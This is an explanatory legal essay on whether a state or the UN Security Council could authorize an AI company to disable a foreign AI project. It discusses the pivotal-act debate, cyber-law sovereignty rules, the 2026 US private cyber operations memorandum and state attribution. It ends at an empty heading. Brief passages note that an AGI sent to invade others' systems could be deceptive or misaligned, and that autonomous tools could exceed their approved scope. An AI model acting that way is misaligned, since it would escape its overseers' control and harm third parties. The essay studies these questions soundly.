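# Whether a state or the UN Security Council could authorize an AI company to act against foreign AI projects

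## What authorizing an AI company would mean

A government, a coalition of states or the United Nations Security Council might one day authorize an AI company to act against a foreign AI project, meaning the development of an AI system on another state's territory. A mandate is a grant of authority to carry out a stated task, together with the limits on that authority. A public body deputizes a private party when it has that party exercise public authority on its behalf, as a government does when it hires a firm to run a prison. Whether a mandate would make the company's action lawful depends on who grants it, what the company does and whose territory the action affects. A lawful action might still not be legitimate.

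Parts of this arrangement already exist. Governments have long hired private firms for security work abroad, and the White House's August 2026 memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, lets vetted companies run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Shutting down a laboratory in another country on a public authority's instructions would be different for an AI developer. Writers on AI strategy have argued for some years about whether a developer should do this at all, and international lawyers have argued for much longer about when one state may interfere in another. The lawyers have mostly considered soldiers and spies, and more recently hackers.

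### The pivotal act and its critics

The strategic argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could match or exceed people at most kinds of mental work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend), made the argument in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. He writes that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and that better algorithms keep being published. Two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, he argues, five others will be able to as well. If the most powerful developers all held back, they would only postpone the danger, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. In his view, building a weak, harmless system does not help either, because a less careful developer will build a strong one a few months later.

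Yudkowsky concludes that whoever first has an AGI they can trust must use it for a "pivotal act", a single very large action that prevents everyone else from building an AGI that kills everybody. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which he doesn't advocate. The example slightly overstates the power that the real act would take, and he uses it because he expects every known pivotal act to remain outside what people can respectably propose. He also thinks no weak pivotal act exists, because stopping all later projects would require a system that is itself dangerous. He discusses what would work but not who may do it, although a good share of the world's GPUs will be outside the developer's country, wherever that is.

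Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had objected to this line of thought two months earlier in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), after hearing it from dozens of people. He accepts most of its premises, including that AGI could cause human extinction and that if the first group to build a safe one lets other projects continue, one of them will probably end in disaster. (He would rather say that "the world" lets them continue, and much of his case depends on replacing "the first group" with "the world".) But he denies that the first group should therefore build weapons against other developers' hardware. He argues that a company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can then help bring about regulation.

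Critch defines "forcibly" shutting down a project as using methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples include hacking a competitor's systems, wrecking its hardware, flooding the media with campaigns against it, and threatening to do any of these. He also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Staff leave and talk, so other companies learn that this one is prepared to cross their property boundaries. Those companies begin to fear for their physical safety and take more risks to build their AI first. Inside the company, people who have accepted an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world come under pressure to use their advantage before somebody stops them.

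Still, Critch agrees that humanity should develop means of destroying AI hardware in emergencies, and his examples of an emergency include "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". He rejects the idea that AGI developers should be the ones who plan to build those means.

If the problem is that a private company appoints itself, a defender of the pivotal act can reply that the company should first get permission from someone entitled to give it. This partly answers Critch's objection, because the developer no longer makes the decision. But an authorized company would still be an AGI developer with the tools to destroy other people's hardware, which is Idea B with official permission, and a rival laboratory may well fear it more because a government backs it.

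A state or the Security Council might also never grant the permission. One reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* asked what good it does to call this the UN's job if nobody can persuade the UN to care. Another complained on the forum LessWrong that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. That complaint seems fair. Critch replied that a critic who analyses only the act leaves out the fear and panic that the intention to carry it out causes beforehand. That is true, but it doesn't compare the two difficulties.

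Critch offered an alternative that June, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Several states and companies would each carry out part of the change, and no single institution would impose the whole. He imagines a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. Different parties would design the devices, build them and install them in their own jurisdictions. Dividing the work this way doesn't solve the problem of states that never agreed to the plan. Yudkowsky asked in the comments what sort of violence Critch envisaged against countries that do not want to submit their computers to monitoring. Another reader asked what such a system would do if it were in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia.

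*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states themselves "will act to disable threatening AI projects" before a rival can gain a monopoly or lose control of its system. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The prediction leaves open whether the law allows states to do this. A mandate for a company would combine the state's authority with the company's means, which the state may not have.

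### Company A and the laboratory in state Y

An invented case makes it possible to test one source of authority after another against the same facts. Company A, an AI developer, has its headquarters in state X. A private laboratory in state Y is running the training of a new system, and A's researchers believe that the finished system would escape its makers' control. State Y knows of the project, has not forbidden it and does not consent to interference from outside. Nobody has yet come to harm. Company A wants the training stopped, and it could do four things, each more severe than the one before:

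1. It refuses the laboratory chips, cloud computing or access to its own models.
2. It enters the laboratory's computer systems without permission in order to observe the training, and changes nothing.
3. It halts the training remotely and leaves the equipment intact.
4. It destroys the hardware.

The case is much smaller than a pivotal act, which would have to deal with every dangerous project and whatever came after them. It does not specify whether A is right about the danger or how powerful state Y is. Y's power makes little difference to the legal definitions but greatly affects what the Security Council can do. The laboratory is private, so attacking it would not be attacking an organ of Y's government, but it is on Y's territory and subject to Y's laws. A might also leave some of the work to its own AI. Critch counts that as a separate danger, because an AGI that invades other people's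 property on its makers' instructions could be deceptive or misaligned, and a public body that thought it had authorized a company would then have authorized something the company may not fully control.

### What a mandate might supply

Company A could want four different things from a public body, and the word "authorized" can blur the differences between them. A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* raised a similar problem with the word "legitimate". If somebody had developed a COVID test in 2020, the reader wrote, one could object that the test didn't work, that it had side effects or that the regulator had not approved it. Calling the test "not legitimate" blends these objections, as if each implied the others. Critch agreed and changed his wording.

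Company A might want permission under domestic law. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, presumably including state X, and X can lift its own prohibition for A but not Y's. Unlike the other three actions, refusing to supply chips or cloud services may need no permission, because a company may generally choose its customers within the limits of its contracts and competition law.

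Permission under international law is harder to get, because the rules in question protect state Y and X cannot waive Y's rights. Y's consent would remove most of the difficulty, but in this case Y does not consent. The remaining possible sources of permission are the exceptions in international law and the powers of the Security Council.

Protection from liability differs from permission, which makes an act lawful under a particular body of law, because it shields A and its staff from legal consequences even where the act is unlawful. X might bar lawsuits in its own courts or promise to cover A's losses, but it could hardly stop a prosecutor in Y from charging A's engineers, or a third country from arresting one of them at an airport. The difference already matters to companies considering joining the American programme. *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber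 Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (Mondaq, 2026), a legal commentary, warns that many of the intrusions envisaged under the programme "remain unlawful in the U.S. and around the world", and advises companies to assess the legal risks carefully before they contract with the government.

Legitimacy, the standing that gives those affected by a decision reason to accept it, is distinct from legality. A valid permit from state X may give people in Y no reason to accept what A does to a laboratory in their country. Conversely, people in many countries might welcome the end of a reckless project and not think less of A for breaking the law.

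### Sovereignty, intervention and force

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive right to govern its own territory. It shapes the state's jurisdiction, which has two kinds. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules, some of which can reach conduct abroad. For example, X may forbid its companies to supply the laboratory in Y, wherever the goods are. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to carry out rules by coercion, such as search, seizure or arrest, and it normally ends at the border. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. X might therefore pass a law against dangerous training runs anywhere in the world and still have no right to send officers to Y to switch off the machines.

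It is less clear whether the same holds for officers who enter over a network. The British government said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule of sovereignty that forbids cyber operations below the level of prohibited intervention. France said the following year that another state can breach its sovereignty merely by penetrating its systems. This disagreement matters most for Company A when the company only enters a system and observes, because doing so neither damages anything nor forces anyone to do anything.

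Prohibited intervention is coercion of another state, short of force, in matters that it may decide freely. The standard authority is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The Court found that American support for the contra rebels broke the rule, but it did not regard the American trade embargo and aid cuts as a breach. Refusing to supply chips and cloud services resembles that embargo. A remote halt looks more like coercion. The dispute would then be over whether Y may freely decide to host the training, and X could argue that a project endangering every other country is no longer Y's business alone.

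A use of force is conduct grave enough to fall under the ban in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. The Charter does not define force. Bombing a data centre clearly counts, but the threshold for cyber operations is disputed. Under a common test from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by international experts, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Destroying the laboratory's hardware would probably meet that test, even if A acted entirely from its own offices. The remote halt is harder to classify because it might waste months of work and a very large sum of money while leaving every machine in working order. Some governments look mainly for physical damage or injury, while France has said that it does not rule out a use of force without any physical effects.

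Article 2(4) of the Charter applies to states. If Company A breaks into the laboratory entirely on its own, it commits crimes under Y's law, but that alone does not put X in breach of the Charter. X's responsibility for the break-in depends on attribution, the legal rule by which conduct counts as the act of a state or an international organization. A mandate could make A's conduct attributable to X.

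The Charter makes two express exceptions to the ban on force that matter today: self-defence against an armed attack, and Chapter VII, under which the Security Council can impose or authorize coercive measures. The Council has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then require states to take measures short of force, such as cutting off trade or communications, and if it considers these inadequate, it can turn to force. The Council has no army of its own, so it has relied on authorizations, which permit the named parties to use force but do not oblige them to. It has usually addressed these to states. UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's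 decisions, so an authorization under Chapter VII can make an intrusion on Y's territory lawful even if Y never consented to that intrusion.

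## What one government can authorize

State X can permit Company A to do almost anything under X's own law. It can exempt the company from its hacking statute, pay it and put its engineers under government supervision. But X cannot give A a right to act inside state Y, because X has no such right itself. Lawyers usually trace this limit to the Lotus case, a 1927 judgment about a collision at sea.

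### The *Lotus* judgment

In August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* ran into a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, sinking it and killing eight people. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over what a French officer did on a French ship, and the two governments agreed to let the Permanent Court of International Justice decide. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case in Turkey's favor.

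The Court held that a state may not exercise its power abroad unless custom or a treaty permits it. This ban would have prevented Turkey from sending police to Marseille to arrest Demons, but it did not help France because Turkey had arrested him in a Turkish port. Turkey won because the Court also held that a state may generally apply its laws to people and events abroad unless a particular rule forbids it.

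International lawyers have criticized this generous view of lawmaking for decades, and later treaties barred states in Turkey's position from prosecuting after such collisions. Hardly anybody disputes the ban on exercising power abroad, which is the rule that matters to Company A. If state X outlaws dangerous training everywhere, it may arrest the laboratory's director when she changes planes in X, but it gains no power over her machines in Y. X cannot solve this by hiring a company to switch them off, because it cannot delegate a power it does not have.

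In 1990, men promised payment by the US Drug Enforcement Administration seized Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a Mexican doctor, at his office in Guadalajara and flew him to Texas, where federal agents arrested him. American prosecutors suspected him of helping to torture one of the agency's officers. Mexico protested. The US Supreme Court held in 1992 that he could stand trial because the extradition treaty did not forbid abductions, although the majority acknowledged that this one might have violated general international law. So a country's courts may accept the results of an operation that the country had no right to carry out abroad.

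### Entry over a network

Unlike the men in Guadalajara, Company A's engineers would work remotely. Since Britain and France set out their opposing views on whether remotely entering computers in another state breaches its sovereignty if it does no damage, other governments have taken sides. Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, said in March 2020 that state practice was not widespread and consistent enough to show a general prohibition in customary law. The African Union, which has 55 members, took the position in January 2024 that any unauthorized access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful. If A acts for X, A's second action, in which the engineers only watch, breaches Y's sovereignty on the African Union's view but not on the British view.

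These statements mostly concern spying and military operations. A remote police search is harder to defend, because police work is the plainest example of the power that the *Lotus* judgment confines to a state's own territory. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* has a separate rule for police work, which requires either the other government's consent or a specific permission in international law. One such permission, in the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, lets police in one member state open data stored in another if the data are public or if someone with lawful authority to disclose them agrees. The laboratory would presumably not agree. Governments would also hardly have negotiated so narrow a permission if they had believed that their police could already search foreign computers at will.

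In 2000, the FBI copied data from computers in Chelyabinsk without Russian consent. Its agents invited two Russian hackers, Vasily Gorshkov and Alexey Ivanov, to a job interview at a fake company in Seattle, recorded the passwords the men typed, and used them to get into the computers. The agents got an American warrant before they read the copied data, and a federal judge in Seattle admitted it as evidence. But the Russian security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents for unauthorized access under Russian law.

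How X describes Company A's intrusion therefore matters. X could use the British argument to defend the intrusion as espionage, but the older and stricter rule applies if X describes it as law enforcement. The American programme uses the law enforcement description because of American criminal law.

### The PlugX and Lumma operations

Governments usually respect the territorial limit when they clean up or shut down criminal networks, even where the technology would let them ignore it. PlugX is a malicious program that gives its operators remote control of a computer. According to the US Justice Department, the Chinese government paid the hackers who developed the version discussed here. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid about seven dollars for the internet address that many infected machines contacted for orders. The program included a command to delete itself, so whoever held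 the address could in principle have removed it from any machine that still contacted the address, in any country.

Nobody used the deletion command worldwide. French authorities began a clean-up in July 2024 under an investigation by the Paris prosecutor, and worked with partner countries through Europol, the European Union's police agency. The FBI tested the command and, from August 2024, obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. The warrants covered only computers in the United States. By the time the last one expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had deleted the PlugX malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks. Sekoia offered the same procedure to other governments under the name "sovereign disinfection" and left each to decide about the machines on its own territory.

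The FBI needed warrants even in the United States, because it was entering victims' computers without their permission. Since 2016, a federal rule of criminal procedure has allowed one judge to approve such entries across many American districts, but the rule does not cover computers in France.

Microsoft led the action against Lumma, a program that criminals rented to steal passwords and bank details. The company counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers over two months in the spring of 2025. That May it sued in a federal court in Georgia and won an order that let it seize, suspend or block about 2,300 domains Lumma depended on. The Justice Department used its own warrants to seize five domains that Lumma's customers used to log in. Europol and Japan's Cybercrime Control Center helped suspend infrastructure in Europe and Japan. Microsoft had traced the main developer to Russia,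 where none of these orders applied, and within a few weeks security researchers saw Lumma recovering.

Both operations follow the usual pattern. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, note that American law enforcement has generally carried out takedowns under court orders or with foreign partners acting within their own jurisdictions. Company A has no partner in Y. If the laboratory rented some of its computing from data centres in X, a court in X could still order their owners to switch that part off, but it has no such power over machines in Y.

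### Refusing to supply the laboratory

Company A's first action, refusing to supply chips, cloud computing or access to models, takes place wholly at home, and X can order it as well as allow it. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Its foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to chips made abroad with American technology or software, so a factory in Taiwan may need US permission to sell to a customer in Shanghai. The rule applies to conduct abroad, but the US government enforces it at home, through fines, prosecutions and the threat of cutting a company off from American technology.

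Other countries do not always accept that American law can bind companies abroad. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to delay a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by forbidding foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign firms with American licences, to supply equipment for it. The European Community protested that this violated international law. A court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its goods despite the ban, which Washington lifted that November. China challenged the current American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security is not a matter for the WTO.

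Chip controls also leave a gap for rented computing, because the US Commerce Department has long held that renting a customer time on a computer is not in itself an export of the computer. In May 2025 it warned cloud providers that they may need a licence if they know that a customer based in China will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That warning would not cover a private laboratory that is merely careless, so X would need a broader rule.

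Companies can also refuse service on their own initiative. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from China and other countries where it does not offer its service. Governments can coordinate such refusals, too. *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims' cash* (Markovic, 2026) describes a US Threat Disruption Center that links police with private firms so that they can pause payments from victims to scammers. A bank can pause its own customer's transfer without breaking into anyone's computer.

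Refusing to supply the laboratory in Y is the only action that X can authorize with confidence, but it may also achieve the least. The laboratory is already training its system. If it owns its chips and needs nothing more from abroad, a ban on new sales will hinder its next project but won't stop the current one.

### The August 2026 memorandum

In spring 2026, American officials denied that they would let companies conduct offensive cyber campaigns. The national cyber strategy released that March had called on the government to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher 2026, *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*). People in Washington began to talk about letters of marque, the licences with which governments once let private ships capture enemy vessels. Thomas Lind, a White House cyber adviser, replied, "We’re not interested in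 fighting pirates with pirates" (The Record, *White House pours cold water on cyber ‘letters of marque’ speculation*). The same week, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that companies engaging in offensive campaigns was "not what we're talking about".

Five months later President Trump signed the August 2026 memorandum. Lind's denial is arguably consistent with it, since the programme doesn't license companies to attack on their own, but Cairncross's is harder to reconcile with it.

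The White House memorandum gives the work to the National Coordination Center, which grew out of a January 2025 executive order on immigration. Two executive directors oversee the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. A company's path to an operation has five steps:

1. The government vets the company, which must be American, for technical skill, a record of successful cyber operations, the security of its premises and the reliability of its staff.
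2. The company signs a contract with Justice or Homeland Security. Either department may demand a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks the contract.
3. The company gathers information about a criminal group and proposes an operation. The information may come from public agencies or from other businesses, and the company must disclose its agreements with those businesses.
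4. Officials check that the proposal will not collide with the work of the military, the intelligence agencies or other departments. The directors review it, and the company may not act until it has their approval and directions in writing.
5. The company carries out the operation under government supervision. If it discovers that it has gone beyond the approval, for instance by entering a computer in the United States, it must stop and notify the centre at once.

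The centre also reviews each company's place in the programme at least once a year. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private Sector Participation* (2026), describes a design based on government approval and "operational control". Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, writes in *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) that the companies rely entirely on the government's authority and gain none of their own.

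The supervision is this tight because of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to damage one intentionally. Subsection 1030(f) exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law-enforcement or intelligence agency. The memorandum describes the programme in nearly the same words and requires every operation to take place on the government's behalf. If a company's intrusion counts as the agency's activity, the company commits no crime under the statute.

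No court has directly decided whether the exemption covers a company, as Cooper and Chertoff point out. Courts have also said little about what "lawfully authorized" means, because agencies have usually had a court order and haven't needed to argue the point. The wording suggests that the exemption grants no power itself and protects only activity that another law already allows. It is unclear whether a company would need a judge's approval as well as a director's signature, and the answer may depend on where the target is. The FBI seems to want a judge's approval for its own tools. Mondaq's *Declassified*, a summary of the FBI's September 2026 cyber strategy, describes the bureau's programme for remote surveillance and disruption as court-authorized.

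The exemption also leaves in place the hacking laws of the fifty states and of every foreign country, and the memorandum does not address lawsuits by third parties. Companies' lawyers worry that immunity may not protect cyber operators backed by the government (see Weinstein, Podair and Saini's October 2026 legal commentary, *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*).

The memorandum left most of the practical detail to operating procedures, which the two directors had to settle by 11 October 2026. Every operation must comply with them. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved how to pay or protect companies. In late November, the White House announced that it would reorganize its cyber teams under two councils,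 according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. One of them, the Homeland Security Council, helps write the procedures.

As of December 2026 there is no public sign that the procedures are finished or that a company has carried out an operation. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish the procedures and places part of the workflow in a classified annex. The directors must submit a first report on the programme in February 2027, but to two White House officials rather than to Congress.

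### Company A under the programme

Suppose that X is the United States and that A has joined the programme. A target must be a foreign group that conducts cyber-enabled crime against the US government, an American person or American interests. It must not be an institutional part of a foreign government or operate wholly under a foreign government's direction. The laboratory in Y is foreign and private, but it does not qualify as a target because it has not committed a cyber-enabled crime. On these facts, building a dangerous AI system is not a crime of any kind, since Y has not forbidden the project and nobody has yet been harmed.

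The laboratory would look much more like a target if it had also broken into A's network and stolen the design of A's model. The memorandum does not define "cyber-enabled crime", so officials might stretch the term to cover lesser wrongs, such as opening accounts under false names to copy a model's answers. A could then propose an operation in response to the theft when its real aim was to stop the training. The rules would require A to disclose its contracts with businesses that supply it with threat information, but the memorandum does not expressly ban proposing an operation against a competitor.

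Ties between the laboratory and Y's government would not necessarily protect it. The definition excludes only groups that are part of a government or wholly under its direction, and officials must presume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A laboratory that takes subsidies from Y, or does some of its work for Y's army, could still count as private. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an early analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats all groups associated with a state as off limits, which is broader than the actual exclusion.

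If the laboratory did qualify as a target, the memorandum's definitions would fit A's remaining actions rather well. A's second action would be a "cyber surveillance operation," which the memorandum defines as entering a system without authorization, mainly to collect information, with the intent to remain undetected. The definition of a "cyber effects operation" includes disrupting and destroying systems, so it would cover the remote halt and, on its face, the destruction of the hardware.

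But the directors cannot approve an operation likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Wiping a scammer's server presumably falls below that threshold, while destroying a laboratory's worth of AI hardware probably does not. Whether the halt falls below it is uncertain, for the same reasons that the halt is hard to classify. Cooper and Chertoff observe that the memorandum leaves open whether anyone above the directors may approve such operations or no one may.

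The requirement that the centre conduct the programme in accordance with the "international obligations of the United States" could cause more trouble than the definitions. If international law forbids one state's police, and those who act for them, to enter computers in another state without permission, then an intrusion into Y breaks the programme's own rules. American lawyers could answer, along the lines of Ney's speech, that no general prohibition exists. That answer is weaker here than it would be for the military, because the memorandum places these operations within "operations carried out by Federal law enforcement", a description that helps under subsection 1030(f) but hurts under the *Lotus* rule. In any case, the laboratory could not enforce the clause in an American court, since the memorandum creates no rights that an outsider can rely on.

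### What a wider programme would need

A President could remove the first obstacle by signing a new memorandum that named "foreign projects likely to produce an uncontrollable AI system" as targets. The memorandum alone would not satisfy subsection 1030(f), which protects only the lawful activities of law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. Because law-enforcement agencies investigate crimes, Congress would probably first have to make dangerous training a crime and extend the law to conduct abroad. *Lotus* leaves states considerable room to extend their laws in this way.

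The President could instead give the task to an intelligence agency. The covert action statute requires the President to find in writing that the operation supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security, and to report it to the intelligence committees of Congress. The finding may not authorize anything that violates the Constitution or an American statute. Subsection 1030(f) also covers intelligence agencies, though again no court has ruled on whether a company can share their exemption. The armed forces have their own statutory powers for cyber operations, and CSIS notes that neither the Justice Department nor Homeland Security has them. Under the present memorandum, A could not simply go from halting a training run to destroying a data centre.

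Unlike the President, Congress can override state hacking laws and bar lawsuits in American courts. CSIS recommends that Congress give participating companies blanket legal protection at first and reconsider after a year. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let the President issue them against foreign cybercriminals. A letter of marque would come closer than the August memorandum to deputizing a company that runs its own operations, and the government would give up much of the control that the memorandum requires.

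American law may even permit an open breach of international law. In 1989 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the President could order the FBI to make arrests abroad in violation of customary international law. The opinion remains controversial, and even if correct, it settles only what American law allows. Y would keep its own hacking laws and its right to protest, and its courts would have no reason to treat an American statute as a defence. Only Y's consent, or an exception in international law such as self-defence, could change the legal position between the two states.

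### The case for the programme and the case against it

Supporters of the present programme mostly point to the size of the problem. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, the White House fact sheet that accompanied the memorandum. Federal agencies cannot keep up, and large technology companies own much of the infrastructure that criminals use and can often see an attack before the government does. CSIS says some of these companies have intelligence capabilities close to those of a state, and expects the programme to allow faster and larger-scale action against ransomware gangs and scam compounds. It also hopes the programme will help small firms enter a market that the usual defence contractors dominate.

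Microsoft's part in the Lumma operation gives the argument some force because it shows how much a company can contribute, but Microsoft did this with a court order and without the new programme. Lumma's quick recovery suggests that taking down infrastructure may not achieve much while the people behind it remain free. More operations might keep such groups permanently disrupted, or the groups might just recover each time. The loss figures don't show which is more likely. CSIS itself suggests starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets.

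Critics worry first about hitting the wrong target. Some criminal groups take money or orders from a state, and some state hackers commit crimes in their spare time. Telling them apart can take months of intelligence work, CSIS warns, by which time the chance to act may have passed. Careful approval therefore conflicts with the speed that supporters want. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*, identifies Russia as the hard case because the line between criminal hackers and the government there is so difficult to draw. The memorandum's presumption that a group is private speeds up approvals, but it also makes targeting a state-linked group by mistake more likely.

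For an AI laboratory, the likely mistake would instead be about whether its system is dangerous. People may disagree about that even when everybody knows who runs the laboratory and where it is. Much of the evidence would come from developers with the expertise to assess such systems, including A, which competes with the laboratory. A review that checks whether a target is a criminal group would not help much in judging whether the system is dangerous.

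The second worry is escalation. *Private Sector Hackers*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, warns that operations against criminals could provoke stronger cyber campaigns by hostile states that work with them, and that participating companies could be among the victims. AI adds to the risk of going too far by accident. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* predicts that autonomous tools will outpace human oversight, which would make a company more likely to exceed its approval and forfeit its bond. A tool might also finish an operation before anyone noticed an error, in which case a duty to stop on discovering one would do little good.

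Other governments can also copy the arrangement. Sixteen days after Trump signed the memorandum, China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law for the first time since 2010. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* calls this a similar move because the law concerns mobilizing civilians and civilian resources. The timing alone does not show that China was responding to the memorandum, and a revision of that size was probably under way well before August. Still, if X may send a company into a laboratory in Y because X considers the work there dangerous, Y can claim the same right against laboratories in X, including Company A's.

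## Who answers for a company that acts for a state

If state X gave Company A a mandate, international law would probably treat the company's break-in as X's own act. State Y could then demand that X end the break-in and pay for the damage, and could still prosecute A's engineers.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on attribution in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The UN General Assembly took note of the articles but did not turn them into a treaty. Courts still treat most of the attribution rules as customary law. These rules determine whose act something was, while other rules, such as the ban on force, determine whether it was lawful. For example, if X orders A to stop selling chips to the laboratory, A's refusal to sell is X's act,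 but it ordinarily doesn't breach any of X's obligations.

Article 5 covers private bodies when they exercise "elements of the governmental authority" that a state's law has given them. The official commentary, in the International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001), gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for how the company uses those powers, but not for how it sells tickets. The state is responsible even if it doesn't control the company's decisions. If a statute gave A the task of disabling dangerous AI projects, X would be responsible even if A chose every target itself.

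X might try to avoid this by legalizing such break-ins for everyone, just as the law lets any householder fight off a burglar. Under the commentary, Article 5 does not cover general permissions like this, but X would still have duties of its own. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. A law inviting companies to attack foreign laboratories would be hard to reconcile with that duty, although the United States has doubted that such a general duty binds states in cyberspace.

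Article 8 applies when a company acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, even if no law gives it public authority. The American programme easily fits this article because US officials approve and supervise every operation, so the United States could hardly deny that an operation was its own.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it as its own. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the International Court did not attribute the initial attack to Iran. But Ayatollah Khomeini then declared that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the Shah, and the Court held that the continuing occupation had become an act of the Iranian state. Praise alone isn't enough, so if A halted the training without permission and X's president called the engineers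 heroes, the act would still be A's. If X then kept the laboratory locked out of its machines to extract concessions from Y, X's conduct would be much like Iran's.

### How much control is enough

States that use private fighters or hackers seldom give them written instructions, so courts have had to decide how much control makes the state responsible. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels and helped plan their operations. But it did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them.

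In the same judgment, however, the Court treated the mining of Nicaragua's ports in early 1984 as an American use of force. The President had authorized an American agency to lay the mines, and people in the agency's pay or under its instructions laid them while American agents supervised. A company with an approved plan and a government supervisor looks much more like the people who laid the mines than like the contras.

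The Court confirmed its strict approach in the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995, and Bosnia argued that Serbia, which had paid and supplied those forces, was responsible for genocide. The Court applied two tests:

- A group counts as an organ of the state, whatever its official status, if it depends so completely on the state that it is merely the state's instrument.
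- Failing that, the claimant must show that the state gave instructions for, or had effective control over, each operation in which the violations occurred.

Bosnia had not met either test. In the *Tadić* case of 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used a looser test, under which a state's "overall control" of an organized armed group was enough. The Court refused to follow that test because it stretched a state's responsibility too far. Serbia had nevertheless broken a separate duty to do what it could to prevent the genocide.

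The strict tests would protect X if it had only funded A's security research and A later attacked the laboratory, but not if X's officials had approved the attack. Y might still have trouble proving the approval, because X would probably keep it secret. In the Bosnian case, Serbia supplied redacted documents of its Supreme Defence Council, and the Court declined to order it to produce the full versions.

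### What Y could do to X

A state that is responsible for a wrongful act must stop it and repair the damage. For a halted training run, compensation could cover the wasted computing time and the cost of starting again. Y could also take countermeasures to press X to comply. These are acts short of force that would be unlawful if they were not a response to X's wrongful act. For example, Y might suspend a trade agreement with X, or break into servers in X and temporarily shut them down.

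Before taking countermeasures, Y must normally ask X to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may act at once where delay would defeat its rights. The countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and they must end once X complies. If A had acted alone, Y could not take countermeasures against X for the break-in, because they are allowed only against a state that has itself done wrong.

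If destroying the hardware were grave enough to count as an armed attack, which is a higher threshold than a use of force, Y could also claim a right to use force against X in self-defence. A's offices and data centres would be obvious targets.

### The Medicare portal

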